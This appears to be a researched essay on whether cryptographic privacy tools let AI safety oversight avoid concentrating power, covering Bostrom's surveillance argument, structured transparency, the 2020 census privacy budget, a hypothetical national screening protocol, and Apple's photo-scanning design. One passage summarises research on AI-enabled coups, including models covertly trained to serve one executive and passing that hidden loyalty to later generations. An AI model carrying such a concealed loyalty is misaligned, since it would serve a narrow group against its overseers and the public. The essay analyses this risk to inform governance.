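# Does privacy-preserving verification remove the conflict between AI safety oversight and concentrated power?

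## The tradeoff, and the tools said to remove it

Privacy-preserving verification means checking that a claim is true while learning little or nothing else about the data behind it. A prover makes a claim about its own data or systems, and a verifier checks it. The core mathematics dates from the 1980s, but people who work on AI safety became interested more recently, because they worry about how much power safety oversight would require. An overseer strong enough to prevent AI disasters would seem to need the power to see what companies, governments and perhaps ordinary people do with their computers, and to stop them. Such an overseer could do a great deal of harm itself. If a company could prove that it had followed the rules without disclosing its files, perhaps nobody would have to create one.

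### Why prevention seems to need a watcher

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest argument for oversight in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly today's, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people have very mixed motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed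 them. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The case for surveillance rests on ruling out the alternatives. Suppose anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Censorship would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method. No government could confiscate all the glass, and deterrence would not stop someone who didn't mind dying. Bostrom thinks even halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows how few of them it would take. The remaining option is to catch people while they prepare, which requires surveillance.

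His illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Algorithms classify what the wearer is doing and pass suspicious footage to human officers, who can send a patrol or a drone. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1 per cent of annual world output. Governments could not safely wait for the black ball to appear before building the system, because construction would take years and the warning might come only hours or days ahead.

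Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, adds that confidence in its falsity would be unreasonable, and declines to say whether the surveillance would be worth having overall. He grants that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow the experiments that would show a better way. He also concedes that, under the hypothesis, it would be enough for a single superpower to become dominant and impose order on everybody else. The argument therefore requires a capacity to prevent catastrophe, regardless of who holds it.

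### Why leaving developers alone is no escape

Leaving AI developers unwatched could also concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could take over a state using AI systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but a workforce of AI systems that obeys one person would remove that check.

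Secrecy helps people who plan to use AI to seize power. The head of an AI company could have its systems trained to serve him covertly. Each generation could build the same loyalty into the next, including the systems an army eventually buys. Executives could also keep the most capable systems for themselves. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internally used models could do. Once AI systems do the research, there may be few employees left to notice any of this.

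Oversight can therefore disperse power as well as concentrate it. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share information about what their systems can do, who uses them, for what, and with how much computing power. This information would go to groups including employees, officials, legislators from every major party and independent auditors. They do not trust the state alone with oversight, because they list heads of state and military officials, along with company executives, as likely coup leaders. They say a single national AI project could reduce racing between companies, free money for safety work and protect the systems better against theft. But it would also leave nobody outside the project with the skill to audit it, and would make the government and the army dependent on one supplier. They advise against centralizing unless other risks make it necessary.

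The scale of oversight may not stay fixed either. Overseeing a handful of companies requires far less surveillance than making everyone wear a monitoring tag, as in Bostrom's case. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls about threefold each year, so smaller groups can often replicate leading systems within a year or two. If a dangerous capability spreads like that, overseers who started with five companies will have reasons to watch five thousand, and the situation will begin to resemble Bostrom's.

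Adding overseers creates the recursive oversight problem, in which everyone who gains access to sensitive information must also be overseen. An auditor who reads a company's secrets can leak them, sell them, or go easy on the company in the hope of being hired. Tools that let auditors do their job while seeing less would help.

### Two claims that come apart

Bostrom suggests a technical solution, which he calls structured transparency. Designers could build a surveillance system that operates only with the consent of several independent stakeholders and gives each decision-maker only the information she legitimately needs. Later authors used the name for a fuller scheme with five components. Bostrom sees perhaps no fundamental barrier to such a system, given "some fancy cryptographic footwork", but he is more doubtful in a footnote. Somebody might subvert the system while it is being built,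 flaws might surface only after a period of normal operation, and even a sound system could inspire imitations that lack its democratic safeguards.

This hope contains two claims that people often conflate. The first is that safety no longer requires giving up privacy, and the second is that it no longer concentrates power.

The Panopticon shows that a system could protect privacy and still leave power concentrated. It already blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. If cryptographers perfected it, so that nobody learned anything about a wearer unless the algorithm detected a forbidden activity, nearly everyone would keep nearly all of their privacy. But some office would still maintain the list of forbidden activities. If it added "organizing a strike", the police would arrive at the homes of strike organizers without breaking any privacy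 guarantee.

Conversely, a system can leave fewer decisions to officials while letting strangers see more of one another's lives. In a variant that Bostrom describes in a footnote, the system sends anonymized footage of suspicious behaviour to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of them vote to investigate.

Officials who cannot read private messages cannot use them for blackmail or to compile lists of opponents, so a real privacy guarantee takes away one source of power. Requiring a quorum, a minimum number of key-holders who must sign before anything happens, takes away another. But the privacy guarantee does not limit the authority to set the rule and act on the result. Bostrom quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez that police might scrupulously respect warrants for many years when using compulsory home cameras,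 but the cameras would still be in place when somebody worse took office.

### Five tools and the trust they still ask for

A *commitment* is a short published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. It works like a sealed bid, which keeps a price secret and stops the bidder from changing it after hearing the others. The digital version usually relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string and produces a completely different string if one character of the file changes. A bidder combines her price with a long random number and publishes the hash of the two. When she later reveals both, anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. Without the random number, a rival could hash every plausible price and look for a match. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar method for AI. A developer would hash a model's weights, the numbers that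 training produces, straight after training, store the hash in several safe places and regularly check that the weights still match it. A match is strong evidence that nobody has altered the model since it was hashed, but doesn't rule out earlier tampering.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel 2021) explains it with two cups. Alice wants to show Bob that both cups hold the same number of balls without telling him the number. She puts a number of balls known only to her into a bucket and announces how many the bucket will hold after she pours in either cup. Bob picks the cup, Alice pours it in, and Bob counts the balls in the bucket. If the cups hold the same number, her announcement is always right. If they differ, it can be right for at most one cup, so she passes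 half the time. They repeat this with a new number of balls in the bucket each time. If the cups differ, her chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in a million (1/2²⁰). Bob never learns how many balls the bucket held at the start, so he cannot work out how many were in the cups.

Newer versions replace the back-and-forth with a short proof that anyone can check. Some of these need a setup stage that leaves behind data that could be used to forge proofs, so the people who ran it must persuade everyone that they destroyed the data. Garfinkel also describes a scheme by Joshua Kroll for decisions such as whom to select for a tax audit. A citizen can verify that an auditing body approved the algorithm without learning how it works. The auditing body can verify that the tax office uses that algorithm without seeing personal data. The proof doesn't show whether the auditing body does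 its job well.

With *secure multiparty computation*, several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A dating app does something similar when it notifies two people only if both have expressed interest, but the company behind the app sees every answer. A cryptographic protocol can do the matching without the company. Garfinkel reports that in 2008 more than a thousand bidders in a Danish sugar beet auction found the winning bids this way, without disclosing their bids to each other or to an auctioneer. Many such protocols split each input into shares that mean nothing separately and give them to different computing parties. The inputs stay private only if these parties do not all collude, because they can reconstruct the inputs by pooling their shares. In some designs, one honest party is enough to prevent this. Someone still has to choose the parties, and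 three servers controlled by one ministry could formally count as separate parties even though the ministry could combine their shares.

*Differential privacy* limits what others can infer about a person from published results. Suppose a small firm publishes its total wage bill every month. If one person joins in June, anyone can subtract May's total from June's to find her salary. If the firm adds a suitable amount of random noise to each total, the subtraction reveals little about her salary, while the totals stay roughly right. The noise is added only to the published totals, so the firm's own accountant still sees every salary.

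*Remote attestation* is a signed statement from a chip about what software it is running. For example, a bank's app may refuse to open on a phone unless the phone's security chip can confirm that the operating system is unaltered. The chip hashes the software at start-up. When the bank sends a fresh random number, the chip signs the number and the hash using a secret key that the manufacturer installed. The bank then compares the hash with a list of approved versions. The bank must therefore trust the manufacturer and whoever keeps the list. Narayanan (2013) observed in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2* that makers now sell hardware and software as a single package that updates itself. Users cannot fully control this package, so they have little choice but to trust the vendor.

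Narayanan also argues that secrecy is only part of privacy. Doctors must be able to override the access controls on a patient's records in an emergency. Encryption cannot determine afterwards whether the emergency was genuine, so a hospital needs audits and people who are accountable for their actions.

These tools shift trust more than they remove it. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2015) wrote that "Cryptography rearranges power: it configures who can do what, from what." He was urging fellow cryptographers to work on resisting the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden had disclosed, but his argument also applies to technical work in general, which changes who has power over whom as a by-product, whether or not the people doing it think of themselves as political.

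### A privacy setting that officials chose

The 2020 United States census is a good example because the political choice there was a single number. The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy after its own researchers had reconstructed individual records from the published tables of the 2010 count. The method has a parameter, epsilon (ε), which people call the privacy budget. In the basic definition, if *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ in one person's record, and *M* is the noisy procedure that produces the tables, then for every possible published result *r*:

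P[*M*(*D*) = *r*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) = *r*]

One person's answers can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε requires more noise, which strengthens the privacy guarantee but makes the published tables less accurate.

An old survey technique gives a sense of scale for epsilon. To answer an embarrassing question, a respondent tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she tells the truth. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She therefore says yes with probability 3/4 if her true answer is yes, and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

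For trial tables in April 2021 the Bureau used a total epsilon of 12.2. Many users of the data wanted more accuracy, and in June a committee of senior officials settled on 19.61 for the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, with 17.14 for the figures on people and 2.47 for those on housing. Taken literally, the bound on what one person's record could change rose from a factor of about 200,000 to about 330 million. That is a worst case over the whole release, so a real attacker would normally learn far less, though the Bureau used a variant of the definition that allows a tiny chance of exceeding the bound. No theorem shows that 19.61 is a better choice than 12.2. More noise protects the one family on a block whose answers stand out, but it hurts a small town that needs an accurate count, or a lawyer who wants to show that a district map dilutes minority votes. The officials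 published state population totals without noise, since those totals decide how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. Alabama sued over the method, and the judges declined to stop it.

The mathematics did what its designers promised throughout. The dispute concerned who should bear the error, and a committee settled it.

### Four questions

The census suggests four questions to ask of any system that promises safety without surveillance: who writes the rule, who sees the data, who can verify the checks, and who acts on the result.

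A committee set epsilon for the census. The Bureau's staff still saw the raw answers, because the noise protects people only from readers of the tables. The Bureau published its code and settings so that specialists could examine them, but most citizens had to rely on the specialists' judgment. State legislatures then used the figures to draw districts.

The five tools bear most directly on who sees the data. They can also help people check the verifiers' work. Garfinkel notes that, given a trustworthy public log, some multiparty protocols let complete outsiders confirm that the parties computed correctly. This doesn't reveal whether a verifier has been captured, meaning that it has come to serve the party it checks or the party that appointed it. The tools can do less about who writes the rule and who acts on the result. A quorum can stop one official from changing a rule alone, but the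 key-holders still have to be chosen under some law or agreement. Even if the proof is flawless, a company that fails it will carry on as before unless somebody has the authority to stop it.

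## Structured transparency: the proposal and what its authors concede

The tools described so far each solve a narrow problem. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes a general way of combining them. It says that a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset standards about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. The paper credits the name to the researcher Eric Drexler. The secret ballot is an ancient example, since everyone learns the totals without learning how their neighbours voted.

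### Why sharing one fact usually means sharing many

Trask and colleagues begin with three obstacles. One of them, the copy problem, is that whoever receives information controls it from then on. If a hospital sends patient records to a researcher, nothing in the records stops her from keeping them and using them for something else, though the law may punish her afterwards.

The bundling problem is that a fact usually comes attached to others. A customer who shows a barman her driving licence to prove she is old enough to drink also reveals her name, address and exact date of birth. She can't cut out the date and show him only that, because he would have no reason to trust the scrap. Garfinkel calls such information "lumpy", and gives the example of a police officer searching bags for weapons, who can't learn anything about a bag's contents without opening it and seeing everything inside.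 A bomb-sniffing dog that never made mistakes would reveal only whether the bag contained explosives.

The usual answer to both problems is a trusted third party, such as an auditor, who sees everything and reports only what others need to know. But somebody then has to watch the auditor, which is the recursive oversight problem. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to AI and adds the edit problem, in which a recipient can't tell whether the holder altered the information before passing it on. For example, a company could submit one model for audit and deploy a different one.

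### Five components

Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five components. Credit scoring, one of their examples, can illustrate all five. Suppose a bank wants to score loan applicants using their pay and their rent history.

*Input privacy* means the bank can compute the score without reading the records, which stay with the employer and the landlord. *Output privacy* means nobody can infer the underlying data from a result. If the bank publishes default rates for each street, a reader shouldn't be able to pick out one household's missed payments. *Input verification* stops the applicant from inventing a salary, because the employer has signed the figure. *Output verification* lets an outside auditor confirm that the bank used the formula it claims to use, and test that formula for bias, without the bank publishing it. *Flow governance* determines who can change these arrangements,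 for example by adding the applicant's social media posts to the formula.

The first four components deal with who sees the data and who can verify the checks. The fifth, flow governance, comes closest to addressing who writes the rules. For this component, Trask and colleagues mainly propose secure multiparty computation, in which several parties share control so that none can change the flow alone. They say trust in such a system need not rest on the threat of legal punishment, because cryptography can make forbidden behaviour impossible.

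That is true of data inside the system. But the system must eventually release a result, and then the copy problem returns. Trask and colleagues admit that no tool can ever truly solve it. None of the five components determines who acts on the result. Once the bank has the score, or the police have a name, they can do what they like with it unless a law or another institution stops them.

### Limits on asking

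Drexler's essay *Security without Dystopia* adds restrictions on the questions investigators can ask. A query budget limits how many questions they can put to a system, and a filter blocks prohibited kinds of questions. Time windows can open recent records while sealing old ones. Overseers can withdraw permissions after abuse, and some permissions can require several key-holders to agree.

He sketches a system for detecting plots such as hijackings and bioterrorism. Inside a secure boundary, AI systems read large amounts of data and follow any clue, but they can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators can then ask a limited number of questions about particular cases. Strong evidence of a serious threat allows more information to be released, much as it might lead a court to issue a subpoena.

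Drexler says that rate limits can block mass surveillance. A budget of 1,000 queries a year would stop human investigators from looking into 100 million people, but it would let them look into every member of the national legislature. The filter has to prevent that, so much depends on who decides whether a query concerns a genuine case. The AI systems also have access to the raw data from the start, so everyone's privacy depends on the boundary holding.

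### Screening a whole country

Garfinkel describes a more radical protocol, inspired by one of Trask's, in which no government agency collects the data. He presents it as a limiting case of what might one day be possible, and says nobody could have built it when he wrote in 2021.

The protocol starts with technology companies, which each keep their own users' records and can read them, as they can now. It depends on that access, so it fails if a company offers end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company that carries a message from reading it. Garfinkel mentions a harder alternative, in which the state would require people to split their data into shares and deposit them with several independent bodies, purely for surveillance. Either way, a government that relied on the protocol would have a reason to discourage people from keeping their data to themselves.

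The agency then writes a classifier, a program that decides who looks suspicious. A simple one might list the people whose phones were near several linked crime scenes, and a more sophisticated one might examine private messages. The classifier must stay below a maximum rate of false positives, innocent people flagged by mistake. Garfinkel suggests that public debate could settle how much suspicion each crime requires. But if the classifier is secret, the public would be debating that threshold without knowing what counts as suspicious.

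An independent auditing body checks the classifier before the agency uses it and monitors the false-positive rate afterwards. Everyone else has to trust the auditors. Garfinkel thinks zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the need for that trust. The agency could use a scheme like Kroll's to prove that it is running the approved classifier, and in theory it could even prove that the classifier is accurate enough, without any auditor. Somebody would still have to assemble test records of known criminals and known innocents. If those records were unrepresentative, the accuracy figure would be misleading even though the proof was valid.

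Next, the agency and the companies run a multiparty computation. The companies supply their records, the agency supplies the classifier, and only the agency receives the output, a list of suspects. The companies don't need to learn what the agency is looking for. This protects investigations, but it also removes a check. When an agency has to ask a phone company for records, somebody at the company can read the request and object. Nobody at the company would notice if a hidden classifier began to pick out union organizers.

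Finally, the agency can ask the companies for more data about the people on the list if a judge approves. The judge is the only outsider in the protocol who considers individual cases, and she becomes involved only after the screening.

The screening itself might not need a judge's permission. Garfinkel suggests that its legal justification in the United States could resemble the one for sniffer dogs. The Supreme Court has traditionally held that using a dog isn't a "search" if the dog reports only unlawful activity, does so accurately enough and doesn't trespass. On this reasoning, the better the cryptography protects innocent people's secrets, the weaker the case for requiring the agency to get a court's permission before screening them.

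### A hundred thousand false alarms

The comparison with dogs depends on accuracy, and the first problem that Garfinkel raises with his own protocol is that classifiers aren't accurate enough, especially for crimes as rare as terrorism. An invented example shows why rarity matters so much. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains 1,000 real plotters. A classifier detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 900 plotters and miss 100. It will also flag 0.1 per cent of 99,999,000 innocent people, which is about 100,000. The proportion of flagged people who are guilty is therefore:

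900 / (900 + 99,999) ≈ 0.9%

Even with a false-positive rate of only 0.1 per cent, more than 99 in every 100 people on the list are innocent. For half the list to be guilty, the rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. Auditors would struggle to confirm a rate that low. To be 95 per cent confident of it, they would have to run the classifier on about 330,000 people they knew to be innocent and find no false alarms.

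A second classifier could help remove innocent people from the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently of it, 810 plotters and about 100 innocent people would remain. But classifiers often make the same mistakes. Both would probably flag a chemistry teacher who orders unusual reagents.

Someone who accepts Bostrom's premises could reasonably argue that preventing the destruction of civilization justifies 100,000 mistaken investigations. But on those premises, the 100 plotters the classifier missed are a serious problem, because even one of them could destroy civilization. The classifier can also search only the data it receives, so it may miss a plotter who uses cash and a notebook.

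False alarms also make Drexler's query budgets hard to set. With 1,000 queries a year, investigators who chose names at random from the list would find about nine plotters. They could find more by starting with the highest-scoring names, if the classifier's scores were informative. But a budget large enough to check the whole list would also be large enough to investigate every judge, legislator and newspaper editor in the country.

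The results are very different for common offences. If 5,000 of a country's 100,000 firms cheat on their value-added tax, a classifier with the same error rates would flag 4,500 of them and only 95 honest firms, so 98 per cent of the flagged firms would be guilty. Estonian researchers developed a multiparty system that detects this kind of fraud by finding discrepancies between firms' declared sales and purchases, without exposing their financial records. In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel said he believed the government had used it, but he wrote in his 2021 report that it was not ultimately adopted.

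So the screening Garfinkel describes would work best on ordinary lawbreaking and worst on the rare, catastrophic plots that are supposed to justify it. A government that built it to stop terrorists would probably find it much more useful for catching tax cheats, and would be under pressure to use it that way.

The cryptography also requires a lot of computation. Garfinkel reported in 2021 that the most efficient multiparty protocols made training a deep learning system take about a thousand times as long. He notes that computing power and bandwidth have historically grown about a hundredfold each decade, so about fifteen years of growth would offset a thousandfold overhead. But ordinary surveillance would benefit from the same growth, so a government would still need far more computing resources to conduct surveillance that protects privacy.

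### What the tools could still achieve

The proponents have a good case when their proposal is compared with what governments and companies do now. Garfinkel says that agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) already collect readable data and limit what individual analysts can look up, but that this protection depends on the agency continuing to restrain itself. In his 2018 talk, he recalled that NSA staff had looked up partners and former partners often enough to have a word for it, "LoveInt". If the records stayed with the companies, agency staff couldn't browse them. A later government might still demand them from the companies, but it wouldn't inherit a complete archive.

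The tools also weaken excuses for collecting data. An energy company can use smart meter readings to reduce waste, but detailed readings can reveal when a family is at home and even which television channel it is watching. Trask and colleagues argue that the company needs only the results of certain calculations, which it could get without holding everybody's readings. They expect that, as the tools mature, companies will be less convincing when they say they need a copy of the data to provide a service. Legislators could then require that personal data stay on people's devices, or that companies process it only in ways that preserve privacy.

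The most important claim Trask and colleagues make for oversight is that small actors could audit information they cannot see. A tax auditor currently has to read a company's accounts. With structured transparency, she could run specific tests for fraud and see only the results and proof that the tests ran correctly. A university or charity that companies would not trust with their files might be able to do the same. Trask and colleagues hope that this could create new checks and balances and distribute power more fairly.

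Structured transparency solves part of the recursive oversight problem, because a society can add overseers without giving each one a copy of the secrets. But a captured auditor can still choose weak tests or keep quiet about a bad result.

Automation could also make some official decisions easier to scrutinize. Garfinkel observes that when a police officer claims a driver looked suspicious, a judge wouldn't normally consider how often the officer's past suspicions had proved correct. If the police used a classifier on large numbers of people, its accuracy could be measured. A judge who knew that fewer than 1 per cent of its flags were correct would have good reason to refuse a police request for a flagged person's messages.

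### What the proponents concede

Trask and colleagues separate ends (who ought to know what) from means (how to enforce the answer). They say that communities with different values will disagree about ends, and they devote the rest of the paper to means. Near the end they return to the distinction and say that one must always ask "ideal for whom?", because the people with the power to design a system may have very different ideals from its ordinary users. They call the tools "morally agnostic" and give the example of a malevolent actor who trains an algorithm on people's online activity, with perfect encryption and differential privacy, and uses the results to manipulate them.

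Setting ends aside is sensible in a technical paper, but it leaves their hope for a fairer distribution of power with little support. The same tools could let a charity audit a ministry or let a ministry screen a charity's donors. The outcome depends on who has the authority to specify the flow of information, which they don't address.

Garfinkel goes further and identifies harms that better privacy protection could itself cause. He says that privacy-preserving surveillance can help enforce unjust laws "in exactly the same way that it aids the enforcement of just laws". For example, a country might have a law against homosexuality that the police rarely enforce, partly because doing so would mean searching people's bedrooms and letters. A classifier that revealed only the names of offenders would avoid those searches and make the law much easier to enforce.

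Garfinkel also sees sensible reasons to be wary of any large expansion of surveillance powers, even if the laws are just and the techniques protect privacy. He can still easily imagine such powers expanding in many countries if the techniques become feasible. In his 2018 talk, he treated public resistance mainly as an obstacle. He said that even someone who did not care about privacy and wanted cameras in every home should look for less intrusive methods, because other people would block the cameras. In his 2021 report, he acknowledges that this resistance can also protect people.

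This concession badly damages the original hope, in which the loss of privacy is only a downside of safety. But that loss also limits how much surveillance a government can get away with. If cryptography reduces the loss, the government may watch more people for more reasons and end up with more power than cruder methods would have given it.

Garfinkel also argues that cryptography could make people more dependent on central institutions, including banks, technology companies and the state, although many of its enthusiasts hope it will do the opposite. If people no longer fear that an institution will misuse their data, they will be more comfortable relying on it and have less reason to look for alternatives. This could concentrate power without any abuse or deception.

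Companies were already starting to sell tools for auditing AI in 2023. Bluemke and colleagues worry that if the network underlying these tools were proprietary, one actor could effectively "own" the system through which society governs AI, so they recommend open protocols like those of the internet. Such protocols would make it easier to replace a bad supplier, but someone would still have to decide which audits count.

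Drexler lists three challenges that grow with a system's scale and scope: its software becomes more complex, it must work reliably despite having more ways to fail and more targets for attackers, and its design, construction and operation must be good enough for people to trust it. In *Security without Dystopia* he suggests that openness about how systems are designed, built and run could help, even between parties who distrust each other. This is plausible for specialists but much less so for ordinary citizens, because the systems with the most power over them would also be the hardest for them to check. Anyone can watch a police dog and hear whether it barks, but very few people could inspect software that screens an entire country.

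In *The limits of cryptographic privacy*, Neha Narula (2025), who works on some of these technologies, worries about what will happen if they succeed. Narula first points out that a zero-knowledge proof can show that someone carried out a computation correctly, but not that the data was accurate or complete. An authority still has to supply facts such as who is a citizen. An authoritarian government can refuse to issue citizenship credentials to people it dislikes, and a private method of proving citizenship won't help them.

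Narula's larger worry is that proofs will become so easy to produce that everybody starts to demand them. A ride-hailing app might ask for proof of creditworthiness, a building for proof of good health, and a dating site for proof of income. Phones would supply the proofs automatically. Because the proofs would not reveal the underlying data, people would have less reason to object, and would end up needing permission for more of ordinary life. "The information is hidden, but the control remains," she writes. If she is right, a society could control more of what its members do even as they disclose less about themselves. Garfinkel's discussion of surveillance is mainly about the state, but any business with something to withhold could exercise the control Narula describes.

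Narula doesn't expect markets to solve the problem, since people tend to choose convenience over privacy and companies make money from data. She wants legislation, including the repeal of laws that require companies to collect specific data, and she objects to using the private sector as an extension of law enforcement. Her position is hard to reconcile with Garfinkel's protocol, which needs companies to keep readable records and search them for the state. If a country followed her advice, the classifier would have much less data to search.

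## Apple's photo-scanning system: who writes the list

In August 2021 Apple announced a system similar to Garfinkel's national screening protocol, but much narrower. iPhones would search their owners' photos for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and Apple would learn nothing about the photos of anyone who didn't have a collection of it. Most technology companies that look for CSAM scan for it on their own servers, where they can see every picture a customer uploads. Apple's system was meant to find the same images while letting the company see far less, but opposition was so strong that Apple postponed it within weeks and never launched it.

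### Thirty matches

The search begins with a list of known child sexual abuse images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the only non-governmental organization in the United States that may legally hold these images, supplies companies with fingerprints (hashes) of them. The hash functions used for commitments wouldn't work here, because cropping a picture would change its hash completely. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes a different kind, NeuralHash, which gives the same fingerprint to a photo and to a cropped, resized or black-and-white copy of it. NeuralHash can only tell whether two files show the same picture, not whether a picture shows abuse, so it would miss a newly taken one.

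Apple compared fingerprints using private set intersection, a kind of multiparty computation that finds the items two parties have in common without revealing the rest. Two hospitals could use it to find which patients they share. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021), Apple's version was a new variant that reveals the overlap only if it exceeds a predetermined size.

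Every iPhone would carry the list in encrypted form. Whenever the phone uploaded a photo to iCloud, Apple's storage service, it would attach a "safety voucher" containing the photo's fingerprint and a low-resolution copy, under two layers of encryption. Apple's servers could remove the outer layer only if the fingerprint was on the list. The phone couldn't tell whether a photo matched. Removing the inner layer required a key, and each matching voucher supplied only a share of it.

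The standard way of splitting a key uses school geometry. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and thirty determine a polynomial curve of degree 29. If the key is the height where the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each voucher holds one point on the curve, anyone with thirty points can work out the key. With twenty-nine points, every possible key remains equally likely.

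Apple might still have counted the outer layers it could open and learned how many matches an account had. To prevent this, phones would mix in decoy vouchers that the servers couldn't distinguish from real matches until the account passed the threshold. After that, the servers could open the matching vouchers but no others. A second fingerprinting method would check the matches, and then an Apple employee would look at the low-resolution copies. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could appeal.

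The threshold was there to prevent false alarms. When Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million photos that weren't CSAM, it got three false matches. At that rate, if Apple had acted on single matches, about one in every 3,300 customers with 10,000 photos each would have come under suspicion, or about 30,000 people out of 100 million such customers.

In its security review of the system, Apple (2021) assumed a worse error rate of one in a million and expected to set the threshold at 30 images. It claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be below one in a trillion, a figure its technical summary gives per year. The arithmetic supports this if errors on different photos are independent. For a library of *N* photos, the number of false matches then roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = *N*/1,000,000, so:

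P(30 or more false matches) ≈ e^(−λ) × (λ³⁰/30! + λ³¹/31! + …)

Even for five million photos, this comes to about 3 in 100 trillion. The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, since forty nearly identical pictures of a sunset aren't forty separate chances of an error. The figure also covers only accidental matches. Within 48 hours of the NeuralHash code becoming public, people had created harmless images whose fingerprints matched those of other pictures. Apple relied on the second fingerprint and the human reviewer to catch these.

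The system therefore avoided most of the false alarms that Garfinkel's classifier would produce, but it would miss anyone with fewer than thirty known images and anyone who turned off iCloud Photos.

### The objection to a secret list

Few critics disputed the proofs. Apple published assessments by outside cryptographers, including Mihir Bellare, who wrote in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection* that the system can't see photos that aren't on the list and that users don't learn what is on it. He treated both as virtues, but the second means that users can't tell what their phones are searching for.

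That became the central objection. In October 2021 fourteen security researchers published *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), a long critique of scanning on users' own devices. They included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the pioneers of public-key cryptography, so the critique is unlikely to rest on a misunderstanding of the mathematics. The researchers credit Apple with using some of the best talent in the field and with publishing its design, but they object that the matching works equally well whatever is on the list. A phone would search for the fingerprint of a protest photo as reliably as for any other.

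Abelson and colleagues argue that governments would use the ability to retarget the scanning, writing that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." Australia, Britain and the European Union already had laws that let them make technology companies retarget existing scanning tools, and many other states have weaker legal limits and more they want to suppress. People with good motives could also push for wider scanning. NCMEC's work includes finding missing children, so somebody would eventually suggest adding face recognition.

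The precedent they give is Green Dam, a program that China required on every new personal computer from 2009. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them.

Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, two researchers at Princeton, designed a similar system before Apple announced its own. They raised the same objection to their own work, warning that a service could swap in any other list without its users noticing.

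Secrecy makes the problem hard to fix. Nobody can publish the abuse images, and a readable list of fingerprints would help offenders learn which of their files the system would miss. Even if ordinary users could read the fingerprints, they couldn't tell which came from abuse images. Abelson and colleagues conclude that preventing leaks from such a system is incompatible with holding it accountable.

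Drexler's query budgets would limit how many people investigators could ask about. But adding a single fingerprint to Apple's list would run a check on every phone that used the service, and nobody would have to name a suspect first.

### Apple's replies, tested against a government

Apple wanted users to be able to know that the system worked as advertised without having to trust Apple, or any group of organizations under a single government. It couldn't legally hold the images, so it couldn't inspect how NCMEC made the fingerprints. Apple explicitly assumed, as its critics did, that other pictures might get onto the list by mistake or through coercion.

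The system's main safeguard was a rule that a fingerprint would go onto phones only if child-safety organizations under at least two different governments had each submitted it. If one country's police forced its organization to add a photo of a protest, Apple would discard the entry because nobody else had listed it. The rule is a serious obstacle to a government acting alone, but a smaller one to allies such as the United States and Britain, which were already pushing together for this kind of scanning. Recruiting organizations from more countries would make the rule easier to satisfy, since going from two countries to five would raise the number of pairs that could agree on an entry from one to ten.

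A government with legal power over Apple wouldn't need a partner, because Apple made the rule and could remove it in the next software update.

Apple also promised to ship the same list worldwide as part of the operating system, with no separate updates. This would prevent an agency from secretly putting a special list on one journalist's phone. It would also make additions politically harder, since a fingerprint that one government demanded would end up on phones in every other country. But a state could make a national version a condition of selling phones there. Apple already planned to vary the system by country, since it would ship the same list everywhere but offer the feature only in the United States at first.

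Apple would commit to the list by publishing a single hash of the whole encrypted list on its website, which users could compare with the one on their phones. A match would show that a user had the official list, but not what was on it. Outside auditors, working on Apple's premises, could confirm that the list contained exactly the fingerprints that the organizations had in common, without seeing any images. But the list would still pass the audit if a government had pressured the organizations rather than Apple.

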